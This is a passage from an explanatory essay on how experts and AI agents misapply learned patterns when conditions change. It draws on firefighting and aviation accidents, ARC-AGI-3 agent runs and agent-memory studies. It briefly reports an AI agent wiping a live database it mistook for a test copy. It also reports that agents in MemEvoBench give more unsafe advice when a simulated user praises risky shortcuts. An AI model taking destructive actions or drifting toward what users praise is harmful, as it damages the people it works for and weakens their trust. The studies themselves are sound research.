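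The games do test this a little. Later levels combine rules in new ways, and a theory that won the first level may fail on the second, as it did for Opus 4.7. Astra must have revised such theories to finish nearly every game. But in a game, a false theory soon stops working, and the player can see that the level is not over. In the case Antipov described, Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database that it took for a test copy, and the command presumably worked as it would have on a test copy. Claude needed to check which database it was connected to, which did not require discovering any new rules, though a model with a higher score on ARC-AGI-3 might have been more careful.

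Agents cannot solve this by exploring all the time. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. Costs will fall, but an agent that investigated every routine step would still be slow, and some of its experiments would do harm. An agent has to choose which steps to investigate, and it bases that choice on the same cues that make the situation look routine.

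After the housing association switches to heat pumps, a tenant's message about cold water and a clicking noise still reads like a boiler fault to the agent that sorts repair requests. A model as capable as Astra could probably learn how heat pumps fail from a manual, but the agent has no reason to open the manual unless something makes it ask what kind of heating the tenant has. A useful test would let an agent succeed with one set of rules for a while, then change a rule without changing how anything looks, and penalize every experiment. ARC-AGI-3 scores do not measure how an agent would do on such a test.

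## What firefighting and aviation accidents show about expert error

Firefighters and pilots sometimes face situations that ARC-AGI-3 does not test, in which the rules change while the scene still looks routine and a mistake can kill. Official inquiries into the resulting accidents draw on flight recorders, physical evidence and the testimony of several witnesses. These inquiries are a useful check on the work of Klein, who relied mainly on experts' memories, and Kahneman, who relied mostly on forecasts, tests and puzzles.

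### Mann Gulch

On August 5, 1949, fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into remote country) landed in Mann Gulch, a small valley in Montana, to fight a fire of about 60 acres. A local fire guard joined them, and thirteen of the sixteen men died.

*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) made the disaster famous among researchers. Weick, an organisational theorist, writes that the men expected a "10:00 fire", one that a crew can surround by ten the next morning. The transcript of the U.S. Forest Service's *Board of Review of Mann Gulch Fire* (1949) supports him. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, had seen signs that the fire would spread more slowly that evening, and the pilot considered the drop routine. *Mann Gulch Fire* (Rothermel, 1993) quotes a survivor, Robert Sallee, who looked at the fire and decided it "wasn't bad". It was burning along the top of a ridge,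 and the hottest part of the day was over.

Dodge noticed when the fire stopped behaving as expected. He went ahead to its edge and found it almost impossible to get within 100 feet. He told his deputy, William Hellman, to lead the crew down the north side of the gulch towards the Missouri River. He chose a route along the slope because he could not have watched the fire from the valley floor. From the landing area he saw the fire begin to boil up, and he hurried after his men, catching up with them at about 5:40 p.m. Some five minutes later he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and blocked the way to the river, so he turned the crew around. The first men died at about 5:56.

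Rothermel, a fire scientist, estimated these figures by reconstructing those last minutes from survivors' accounts, the positions of the bodies and mathematical models of how fire spreads.

| Stage of the retreat | Approximate time | Crew's speed (feet per minute) | Fire's speed (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the turnaround to where they dropped their tools | 5:45 to 5:53 | 170 | 170 to 280 |
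| From there to where Dodge stopped | 5:53 to 5:55 | 360 | 360 to 610 |
| Beyond Dodge | 5:55 to 5:56 | 400 | 600 to 750 |

In the timber near the river, the fire had been moving at no more than 120 feet per minute. It sped up in the dry grass the men were entering as they left the trees, where the wind was stronger at ground level. Dodge told the board that he had headed for the grass to get away from the heavy timber across the canyon. Most of his experience was in forests, where dense timber makes the hottest fires. If a learned pattern misled Dodge at Mann Gulch, it was probably this link between dense timber and the hottest fires, though Weick mentions the difference between timber and grass only in passing.

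It is less clear that Dodge had a better choice. When the board asked why he had not gone straight up the slope, he replied that it was very rocky and that reaching the top would have been a toss-up.

### The fire that Dodge lit

With the flames about 50 yards behind him, Dodge stopped, lit the grass in front of him and told the men to get into the burned patch. He lay down in the ashes and survived unhurt. He had never used an escape fire and could not recall being taught to set one. But he had been taught to get into burned ground if possible, and because the nearest lay behind 250 to 300 feet of almost solid flame, he burned a patch himself. He understood why the rule worked, so he could apply it in a way nobody had shown him. The light grass had brought the fire close, but it also burned out fast enough for the patch to shelter him. According to *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*,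 an escape fire would have been too slow in timber.

Nobody followed Dodge. Weick argues that the crew had stopped functioning as an organisation. When Dodge told the men to drop their tools, they stopped seeing themselves as firefighters with a leader, and his next order sounded insane. They panicked and fell back on their most practised response, running.

The testimony suggests a simpler explanation. Sallee said that the smokejumpers had always been told a fire slows down at the top of a ridge. They had no training in escape fires, and the ridge "looked so close". Running for the ridge therefore fit a familiar pattern, which was partly right, since Sallee and Walter Rumsey did so and lived. Sallee thought Dodge's fire was meant to slow the main one, and he understood its purpose only when he looked back from the top. According to the board's chairman, Rumsey had also testified that he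 wasn't sure he had understood it. Sallee believed that the others had understood and had made a deliberate choice, but he was ahead of most of them and could hardly have known.

The evidence conflicts on whether the men panicked. Sallee said they "all seemed to act fairly cool". Henry Thol, who had lost a son in the fire and had worked for the Forest Service for thirty years, thought dropping even the shovels was a sign of panic, like a soldier dropping his rifle. He also thought anyone in Dodge's position had one chance in a hundred of surviving.

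The blog post *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015) questions whether Weick's account of the facts is reliable enough to support his theory. This matters because others have extended the theory to later disasters. For example, *Collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) applies it to the deaths of 19 firefighters in Arizona in 2013. Weick's observations about a crew of near strangers are well supported, since Dodge knew only three of the men and had never fought a fire with them. But Weick's account of what dropping their tools meant to the men is conjecture.

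Mann Gulch is also weaker evidence about expert error than its fame suggests. An official letter called the dead men seasoned firefighters, but Dodge said that most of the crew had never been on a fire, and Thol said that his 19-year-old son could barely handle the tools. Dodge, the only man with long experience, noticed the danger first, may have misjudged the grass, and then found a way to survive.

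### When the furniture changed

House fires offer a clearer example of skilled people whose patterns went out of date. Older sofas were mostly cotton over springs, while modern ones are mostly polyurethane foam under polyester. The safety-testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL) furnished pairs of living rooms, one in each style, and lit each sofa with a candle. It timed how long each room took to reach flashover, when nearly everything in the room ignites at once. *Analysis of Changing Residential Fire Dynamics and Its Implications on Firefighter Operational Timeframes* (Kerber, 2012) reports the first three pairs, and UL FSRI's *Comparison of Natural and Synthetic Home Furnishings* adds a fourth from 2020.

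| Pair of rooms | Modern furnishings (min:sec) | Older furnishings (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3:40 | 29:30 |
| Second, different only in the sofa and chair | 4:45 | 34:15 |
| Third, in a larger room | 3:20 | No flashover in 30 minutes |
| Fourth, 2020 | 4:50 | More than 30 minutes |

The second pair is the most informative because both rooms had the same carpet, television, curtains and plastic toys, so the difference between the fires came from the upholstery alone. The two fires released about the same total energy, but the one in the modern room peaked after seven and a half minutes and the other after nearly 37.

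American fire crews take an average of about 6.4 minutes to reach a house after the emergency call. If someone notices the fire and calls within two minutes, the crew arrives about eight minutes after it starts. By then, a fire in a modern living room with enough air would already have reached flashover, while one in an older living room would still be in its early stages. An officer who had learned over many years of sofa fires in older rooms how long flashover takes would now overestimate that time by more than twenty minutes. The commanders in Klein's 1985 study had typically started work in the early 1960s, so many of them had probably learned from fires in older rooms.

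Modern floors can also collapse sooner than older ones. Kerber added the time to flashover to the time that a floor lasted in a furnace test, and estimated that a modern floor could collapse 90 seconds after the crew arrived, compared with 40 minutes for an older one. This is a worst case, because neither floor had a ceiling beneath it. A layer of plasterboard kept the modern floor up for almost 27 minutes instead of six. Still, the lieutenant in Klein's kitchen fire might have had less time for his unease to grow on a modern floor.

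The change also affected what firefighters should do and which signs they could trust. *Study of the Effectiveness of Fire Service Vertical Ventilation and Suppression Tactics* (Kerber, 2013) reports 17 experiments in which UL burned two full-size houses built in its laboratory. Firefighters often open a door, window or roof to let out heat and smoke. But a modern fire may have used up most of the oxygen in the house before they arrive, and the opening then supplies more. Flashover followed an opening in about two minutes with modern furnishings and in more than eight with older ones. With older furnishings, a crew that opened a window too soon usually had time to correct the mistake.

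In many of the experiments, the smoke turned from black to grey as the fire ran short of air, and ten seconds later no smoke was visible. An officer who arrived at that moment would see what looked like a small fire or none, and would naturally open the front door next. The situation is unfamiliar but looks ordinary, and without smoke the officer sees nothing surprising to prompt a different response. Kerber recommends treating every fire as starved of air until there is evidence that it isn't.

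Crews could not easily learn this from experience alone, because training buildings could not reproduce air-starved fires with realistic furniture and real incidents varied too much to teach clear lessons. Some respected firefighters had concluded that a hose can push fire through a house. UL found that water does not push fire, but that opening another path for the air can look the same to someone inside. Like the radar officer on HMS Gloucester, these firefighters had probably observed something real and explained it wrongly.

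UL tested rooms and houses, not firefighters' judgment. The furnishings tests show that officers' old sense of timing no longer fits, but they don't show how many officers relied on it or died because of it. The test rooms also had a wide opening at the front, which gave the fire plenty of air. In a closed house, the fire might run short of air before flashover and grow again only when somebody opens a door.

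As with the housing association's heat pumps, the firefighters could not tell from their confidence in the old patterns that conditions had changed. They needed someone to burn two sofas side by side to show them the difference.

### The wrong engine at Kegworth

On January 8, 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing on its way from London to Belfast when a fan blade broke in its left engine. The aircraft shuddered and smoke reached the cockpit. The pilots throttled back the undamaged right engine and then shut it down. About twenty minutes after the blade broke, the left engine lost power on the approach to East Midlands Airport. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment near the village of Kegworth, and 47 people died.

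Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch examined the crew's reasoning in its *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME* (1990). The captain thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, which, from what he knew of the air conditioning, pointed to the right engine. This inference would have worked fairly well on other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 the left engine also supplied some of the cabin's air. He had about 13,000 flying hours, but he and the first officer had only 76 hours on the 737-400 between them.

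When the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer said, "It's the le... it's the right one." He could not later remember what he had seen on the instruments. The left engine's vibration gauge showed a very high reading, but the gauges were small and the captain seldom looked at them. He had learned on earlier aircraft that such gauges were unreliable, which was another sound lesson that no longer applied.

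The crew disconnected the automatic throttle so they could throttle back the right engine, but disconnecting it also allowed the damaged left engine to settle. The shuddering stopped, as the pilots expected, and this seemed to confirm their mistaken belief that the right engine was faulty. Opus 4.7's win on the first level of ka59 likewise seemed to confirm a false theory.

Better evidence was available for most of the flight, both from the gauge and from the many passengers and three cabin crew who had seen flames or sparks from the left engine. When the captain announced that he had shut down the right engine, nobody told him of the discrepancy. He began to review what had happened, but a radio message interrupted him.

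Poor communication is therefore a serious alternative to misrecognition as an explanation, although both can be true. The pilots' misreading began the accident sequence, and the silence in the cabin allowed it to continue. A passenger who hears a pilot confidently name the right-hand engine may well assume that the pilot knows better, or has simply confused left and right. Even people in the cockpit can find it hard to contradict a captain. Weick's article cites linguists who studied recordings from two other crashes, at Tenerife in 1977 and Washington in 1982. They found that junior crew members often softened their warnings into hints or questions, and that captains were less likely to take up warnings phrased this way.

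### Four minutes in a stall

Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night on June 1, 2009, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus A330 switched to a control mode without its usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

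A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, according to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau. The BEA could not establish what the pilots thought was happening. They may have believed they were flying too fast, since both excessive speed and a stall can come with shaking and loud airflow. About two minutes into the emergency, the pilot at the controls said he had the impression of "some crazy speed", and around the same time he briefly extended the air brakes. If he thought the plane was going too fast, that called for raising the nose, the opposite of what a stall requires.

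Unlike the gauges at Kegworth, some of the instruments on this flight were wrong or misleading. The airspeed readings were invalid for about a minute at most. The flight director, a display that shows pilots where to steer, at times showed a nose-up command. When the measured speed became extremely low, the system rejected the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct action, could then restart the warning and so seem to cause the problem. A crew that followed these signals was not simply applying an old pattern to clear evidence. But the stall warning had sounded for almost a minute before it first stopped, and the altimeters showed a rapid descent.

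The two copilots had not trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, their long experience of normal flights, mostly under the autopilot, was a poor reason to trust their intuition here. On this flight, the pilots had to diagnose a failure and fly by hand at the same time.

### Practised emergencies without the usual cues

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether pilots recognise an emergency when it appears differently than in training. They gave 18 airline pilots three simulated emergencies that airlines must cover in regular training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency twice, once as presented in training and once less predictably, as it might occur on a real flight.

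When the emergencies came in their familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The researchers concluded that pilots get plenty of practice at carrying out the response but little at recognising when it is needed.

Unlike an accident report, this design compares how the same pilots handled expected and unexpected versions of an event. They did worse in the unexpected versions but well in the expected ones, so they did not simply lack the skill to carry out the procedure. The comparison also avoids the bias of studying only flights that ended badly. But 18 pilots is a small sample, and the unexpected versions may have been harder in other ways. Pilots in a simulator also know that something may go wrong, so a real flight could surprise them more.

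Startle could explain some of the difference. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) distinguish it from surprise in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*. Startle is a brief physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise comes from a conflict between what is happening and what a person believed, and it lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits. The BEA gave startle a major role in the loss of Air France 447, and startle is a plausible reason for the first abrupt pull on the controls. It explains the next four minutes poorly, and it explains Kegworth even less well, because the pilots there kept their mistaken diagnosis through a fairly calm descent.

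A failure to recognise the situation is a better explanation for errors that persist. In Klein's terms, the pilots in the simulator had learned the action but not enough of the cues that should prompt it. An airline could test for this weakness by changing how a familiar emergency begins.

### United Airlines 232

In July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 with 296 people on board was cruising over Iowa when its tail engine broke apart. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The manufacturer had considered the loss of all three so improbable that there was no procedure for it.

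The first officer turned his control wheel fully to the left, but the aircraft continued to roll to the right. The captain, Alfred Haynes, reduced power on the left engine and increased it on the right, and the aircraft slowly levelled. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, offered to help. He worked the throttles for the two remaining engines while the others navigated, tried to find a solution and spoke to people on the ground. After about 44 minutes they reached the runway at Sioux City, where the aircraft crashed on landing and 184 people survived.

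The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) that later simulator trials had produced no method of landing such an aircraft that pilots could reliably learn, and that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

This crew improvised much as Dodge had. Any pilot of an aircraft with an engine on each wing knows that uneven thrust makes it turn, and normally has to correct for this, but Haynes and Fitch used it to steer. They had no stored procedure for the failure, but they knew enough about how the aircraft worked to work one out.

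They also had the advantage, unlike the Kegworth crew, that no familiar diagnosis seemed to fit. The hydraulic gauges read zero and the aircraft did not respond to the controls. Like the experts at the oil fire in Klein's study, they knew at once that their experience did not cover the case. They could then see how each change of thrust affected the flight path and learn from it.

Time helped the United crew only because they knew they had a problem. The Kegworth crew had nearly twenty minutes and spent them preparing to land on a damaged engine. United had also trained its captains to ask for advice and its junior pilots to offer it, and Haynes later gave that training much of the credit. It helped him let a fourth pilot operate the throttles. But a captain who believes he has already identified the fault has less reason to ask for help.

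United 232 is good evidence that experts can work out a response to a failure they have never practised. But the crew did not mistake the failure for a familiar one, so the accident provides little evidence about whether experts notice when they make that mistake.

### Judging a decision by how it ended

Accident investigators know the outcome, which the people involved did not know when they acted. In an experiment reported in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who learn the outcome of an event judge it to have been more likely, and do not realise how much the knowledge has affected them. The Mann Gulch board knew the fire had been dangerous before it heard its first witness. Its fire-control adviser, G. A. Gustafson, warned that people might take the tragedy "as proof that everything was dangerous".

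The board had trouble following its own advice. It asked Dodge why he had not lit an escape fire when he first turned back, where the ground was fairly open and the grass much the same. He answered that he had not thought it absolutely necessary at the time. From what he could see, the fire was still 150 to 200 yards away and the crew had a head start. Thol later made the same criticism more strongly. An earlier escape fire might have saved the crew, but the case for lighting one became obvious only after the retreat had failed.

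Accounts of even basic facts, such as when the fire caught the men, can depend on who investigates. Dodge's watch read 6:10 when he could sit up after the fire passed, while a dead man's watch had stopped at 5:56. Weick, drawing on Norman Maclean's book about the fire, reports that another recovered watch read 5:42 and that a member of the inquiry team later persuaded three witnesses to change their testimony about the timing. Rothermel's minute-by-minute reconstruction relies on the 5:56 watch. If that time is wrong, his estimates of how long the men had to recognise each danger may be wrong too.

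Flight recorders reduce this problem but do not remove it. They can show that the left engine was vibrating at Kegworth and that the stall warning sounded on Air France 447, but not what a pilot noticed or believed. Investigators have to infer that from what the pilots said, how they moved the controls and what any survivors remember. The case for misrecognition is strongest at Kegworth because the captain survived to explain his inference about the smoke, and investigators could check it against the aircraft's design. It remains a hypothesis that the crew of Air France 447 believed the aircraft was flying too fast.

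Accident files also leave out most of the occasions when experts got it right. The BEA examined thirteen earlier flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings at altitude. Stall warnings had sounded on most of them, and every crew had kept control. Those flights show that the situation did not make the errors on Air France 447 inevitable. Success can be just as misleading. In 1985 the crew of Japan Airlines flight 123 also lost all hydraulic power and kept their damaged Boeing 747 in the air for about half an hour by varying its thrust, but they hit a mountain and 520 people died. Skill alone does not explain why only one of the two crews reached a runway.

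Accidents can therefore prove that experienced people sometimes act on a false match, and reveal how they kept believing it despite contrary evidence. But accidents cannot show how often this happens, or whether a different expert would have done better. The simulator study comes closer to answering these questions because it gave the same emergencies to every pilot, including those who handled them well. Developers can go further with an AI agent by running it through one episode hundreds of times, with and without the misleading cue, and counting how often it goes wrong.

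## Whether more stored experience makes an agent safer or more rigid

Experience helped mislead the captain at Kegworth, but it helped the strongest chess players see past a familiar move. Each new case gives an agent another pattern to use, which it may also apply in the wrong place. Researchers can remove an AI agent's memory, unlike a pilot's experience, so they can test which effect is larger by running the same model with a full memory, a filtered one or none.

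### How an agent reuses a past case

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the general cycle that an agent with a memory of past cases follows. The memory is a list of past tasks, each paired with what the agent did. When a new task arrives, a program turns its description into a list of numbers, compares that list with those of past tasks, and picks the few closest. The agent reads these cases as examples, then copies or adapts the old actions. Afterwards, a rule determines whether to store the new case and whether to delete any old ones.

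Surface resemblance enters at the comparison. The program compares descriptions, so a fact that nobody wrote down cannot affect the match.

Suppose the housing association's agent keeps such a memory. A tenant whose flat now has a heat pump writes "no hot water and a clicking noise". The three closest cases are all boiler faults that ended when the tenant pressed reset, so the agent recommends a reset. It doesn't work, and the tenant gives up and pays a private engineer, but the system closes the request as solved and the agent stores the case as a success. A week later, a neighbour with the same heat pump sends the same message. Even if the agent now checks what kind of heating she has, it will find a case where a reset seems to have fixed that model of heat pump.

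*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, uses the term "skill shadowing" for the error of reusing a procedure that worked before the agent's goal or surroundings changed.

### When the memory fills with mistakes

Xiong and colleagues tested several storage rules on three agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One agent answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each started with 100 to 180 cases.

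| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases that an automatic check approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

When the first two agents stored everything, they ended up with more than 2,000 cases each and did worse than with their small starting memories. This seems to be because agents copy the outputs they retrieve. The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output, whether or not the old output was right.

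The best results came from a check that had access to the right answer, which an operator seldom has. The automatic check helped greatly with hospital records but made the driving agent perform worse than if it had stored nothing. Deleting cases that had repeatedly led to poor results also helped or hurt depending on the check. The network agent improved from 63.3 to 67.7 percent with the reliable check but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent with the automatic one.

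The researchers also gave two of the agents the tasks one type at a time, and performance changed little. That is encouraging, but the right answer to each task stayed the same, unlike in the heat pump example.

### Old routes through changed rooms

Training can leave similar habits in a model's weights, where an operator cannot simply delete them. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied such habits in an agent that searched simulated homes for objects such as a mug. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on expert example runs, then tested it in new homes with similar room layouts but with the objects in different places. In 84.5 percent of its searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order it had learned in training.

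The 84.5 percent figure counts repeated routes, which can succeed, since the kitchen is a sensible first place to look for a mug. Bae and colleagues add that more than half of the failures occurred on such routes, but the agent followed them in about five searches out of six, so that would be true even if the routes did no harm. The fine-tuned models were small, Llama 3.1 8B for one set of homes and Llama 2 7B for another, and the researchers do not name the model beside the figure. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini repeated itself heavily without any fine-tuning. Only 21 percent of its action sequences were distinct, although the layout and the target's location changed every time.

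The proposed remedy has the agent estimate how likely the object is to be in each place, revise the estimates after every look, and search next where it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the location most. In unseen ALFWorld homes, agents using this method succeeded 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for an ordinary fine-tuned agent. In familiar homes the figures were 87.5 and 79.3 percent. The ordinary agent therefore lost about eight points in new homes and the other about two, so rigid habits hurt the ordinary agent's performance, but it still succeeded in most attempts.

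### A past success without its conditions

A stored success can lead an agent to give dangerous advice. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories that mixed sound entries with misleading ones. In one example, a user has often given delivery firms their home address without trouble, and asks whether to give it to a stranger who is buying a used laptop. The unsafe answer treats the two situations as the same.

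The researchers ran 108 such advice tests in areas such as health, finance and privacy. Another AI model judged whether each answer showed the risky behaviour. The researchers also tested three of the nine models with no memory. The table gives these three models' rates of unsafe answers in the first round.

| Model | No memory | Mixed memory | Mixed memory, safety instructions | Mixed memory, correction tools |
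|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3% | 67.0% | 46.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6% | 84.2% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 85.2% | 72.3% | 65.7% |

Giving the agents a tool to rewrite a misleading memory before answering helped more than telling them to be critical of their memories. In these tests the agents could also search the web, so some of the improvement may have come from looking up facts.

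Each test had three rounds, and the agent's answers were added to its memory between rounds. Averaged over nine models, the unsafe rate stayed roughly level, at 76, 78 and 75 percent. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, the rate rose from 76 to 84 and then 86 percent. In these tests, storing bad answers made the agents steadily worse only when the answers were stored with approval.

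The evidence against memory is weaker in a second set of tests, in which agents used tools such as email. Both Qwen models in the table acted unsafely in 77 to 78 percent of first-round cases, with or without the stored workflows. Xie and colleagues planted the misleading entries on purpose, so none of these rates shows how often an ordinary memory leads an agent to act unsafely.

### Lessons with their evidence attached

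Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, used memories that agents had built from their own runs, and measured benefit and harm separately:

Gain = P(success with memory | failure without it)

Regression = P(failure with memory | success without it)

An AI judge traced 184 of 355 failures, or 52 percent, to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. All 355 were on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. Of the 184 lessons, 70 were wrong and 41 were valid but did not apply. In the other 73 cases, the agent misused a valid lesson or overlooked a better one. In one household task, the agent failed after following a rule that the job was finished once an object sat beside a lit lamp, although the run that had produced the rule contradicted it.

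The WikiTrace system stores each lesson with a note of when it applies and a link to the full record of the run it came from. The agent is supposed to open that record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another, comes from a failed run, or leads to an action that doesn't work.

| Memory | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to records | 90.2 | 4.5% |

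The 9.7 percent in the first row comes from running the agent again, since it sometimes fails by chance at a task it can usually do. Any harm from memory has to be judged against that figure, and both kinds of lesson made the agent more reliable by comparison. Three older memory methods raised the average score by only one or two points. One of them, ExpeL, maintains a single list of rules. It reduced success at crafting new items in a Minecraft-like game from 56.3 to 51.0 percent, while WikiTrace raised it to 81.3 percent.

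The links may explain only part of WikiTrace's advantage over lessons alone. Even in runs where the agent never opened a record, WikiTrace did better and the agent reported using fewer lessons. The instruction to question a lesson may have made the agent more selective.

On two benchmarks, memories built from failed runs worked better than those built from successes, and a mixture worked best. But lessons from failures caused the most regressions when the agent could not check them, probably because it is easy to blame the wrong step.

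### Rules or records

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, go further and argue that agents should not keep lessons at all. When an agent follows a faulty rule, its memory records the faulty actions that result, and the agent may later infer the same rule from that record, even after the original rule is deleted. Their agent keeps only records and results. It writes guidance for each task when needed, then discards it.

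Across three benchmarks and three models, this agent succeeded 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.5 percent for one that reused stored records directly and 49.0 percent for one that reused stored rules. Keeping the guidance instead of discarding it cut Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks from 54.7 to 26.7 percent, while the rate for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 96.0 to 92.7 percent. The evidence for the loop is weaker, because Wang and colleagues found associations between old and new faulty rules but did not show that one caused the other.

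Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming work. GPT-5 mini solved 52.3 percent of tasks without memory, 53.4 percent with records of past commands and their results, and 56.0 percent with short, general insights. The useful insights were mostly about how to work, such as inspecting existing code first and testing a change before finishing. Irrelevant details in the records of other tasks often distracted the agent.

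The two results are compatible if the best form of memory depends on how much the new task differs from the one where the memory was formed. Wang's agents stayed in one environment, where the details in an old record often still applied and a hastily drawn rule could omit an important detail. Kim's agents moved between different kinds of work, where the habit of checking carried over but few details did.

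### Practice in one environment and success in another

The same division appears in reinforcement learning, where a model practises by trial and error and training strengthens the actions that earn rewards. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two small Qwen models that were trained in one of five text environments and tested in all five. The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.4 points in the others. Training did carry over to harder tasks within the same environment. After training only on easy shopping tasks, the model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

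The small average effect in other environments combines large gains and losses. Practice at answering questions with a search engine raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, because it had learned to search for the key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Practice in BabyAI, a grid world, lowered the shopping score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. Adding BabyAI to earlier training in a crafting game made the agent's experience more varied but cut its shopping score from 38.3 to 23.0.

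The researchers also trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or mixed together. The two approaches gave similar results and caused little forgetting in most environments. But this left no new environment to test on, so the results are better evidence that an agent can hold several skills than that varied training prepares it for unfamiliar situations.

Practice in exploring may better prepare an agent for unfamiliar situations. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an agent write itself tips after each attempt at a simulated science task, and rewarded it for reaching situations it had not seen before. They then trained it to repeat its successful actions without the tips. On new versions of the tasks, it averaged 75.9 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 33.2 for an agent trained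 with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers gave agents different tasks and let them collect tips, this agent improved quickly, while some conventionally trained agents did worse than the model had before training. The researchers tested only three such changes of task and describe the result as preliminary.

### Recording when a case does not apply

In these studies, the experience that helped agents handle more situations mostly taught them how to find out what a situation required. Agents became more rigid when they stored an answer without the conditions under which it applied, or came to rely on help that only one environment provided. Storing those conditions with the answer addresses the first problem, and one group of agents found a practical way to do this.

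Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, studied agents that could remember only what they wrote in files. The agents seldom reused a whole program from an earlier level. Of the 630 times one program called on another, only 33 crossed from one level to the next. More often, the agents wrote new programs that kept the game's general rules and dropped the details of the old level. Their most damaging error was to carry forward a fixed value that was true on one level but false on the next. The fix that worked was to replace the value with a blank that the agent had to fill in before the program would run.

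The agents' written notes had no such safeguard. The agents added corrections without removing the old claims, and had to check the full game log to settle the contradictions. The damaging error appeared in three runs of a single game, so the repair is promising but little tested.

The housing association could do the same by making the type of heating a required entry in the reset procedure, so that the agent has to look it up before advising anyone. But somebody has to know the entry matters, and nobody had a reason to include it while every flat had a boiler. That is an argument for keeping full records as well as procedures, because a record may preserve a detail, such as the heating unit's model number, that turns out to matter only later.

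## Whether further search corrects a wrong first impression

A common remedy for a wrong first impression is to search, which means working through possible actions and their consequences before choosing one. Games allow a fairly clean test of this remedy because researchers can shorten a chess player's thinking time, or set exactly how many positions a Go program examines, without changing the learned patterns.

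### Grandmasters with less time

If chess skill came mostly from search, grandmasters would play much worse when they had to hurry. In 2003 the psychologists Chabris and Hearst compared how the same top grandmasters played in classical games, where they had about three minutes per move, and in rapid games, where they had less than 30 seconds. A move generally counted as a blunder if a chess program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move the program found. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, summarises their findings and disputes what the results mean.

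The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, 6.85 in rapid games, and 7.63 in blindfold games, which they played at about the rapid speed without seeing the board. Chabris and Hearst called the loss of quality from playing faster "definite and substantial", and concluded that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The players had more than six times as long to think in classical games as in rapid games, but made only about a quarter fewer blunders, a difference of less than two per 1,000 moves.

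Gobet adds that counting blunders is a crude measure, because top players lose more games through small errors that add up than through blunders. But an earlier study, Gobet and Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), gave a similar result. It found that Garry Kasparov played only slightly below his usual strength when he faced a national team of four to eight players at once. With four more matches included, his median performance was 2682 Elo, well above the 2500 that the grandmaster title requires.

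The difficulty of a position can matter more than skill or time. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) compares the moves of online chess players with perfect play. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left, in positions where 40 percent of the possible moves were blunders, blundered less often than players rated 1800 with about 50 seconds left in positions where 80 percent were blunders. Extra time helped higher-rated players relatively more, perhaps because they had more knowledge to use in their search.

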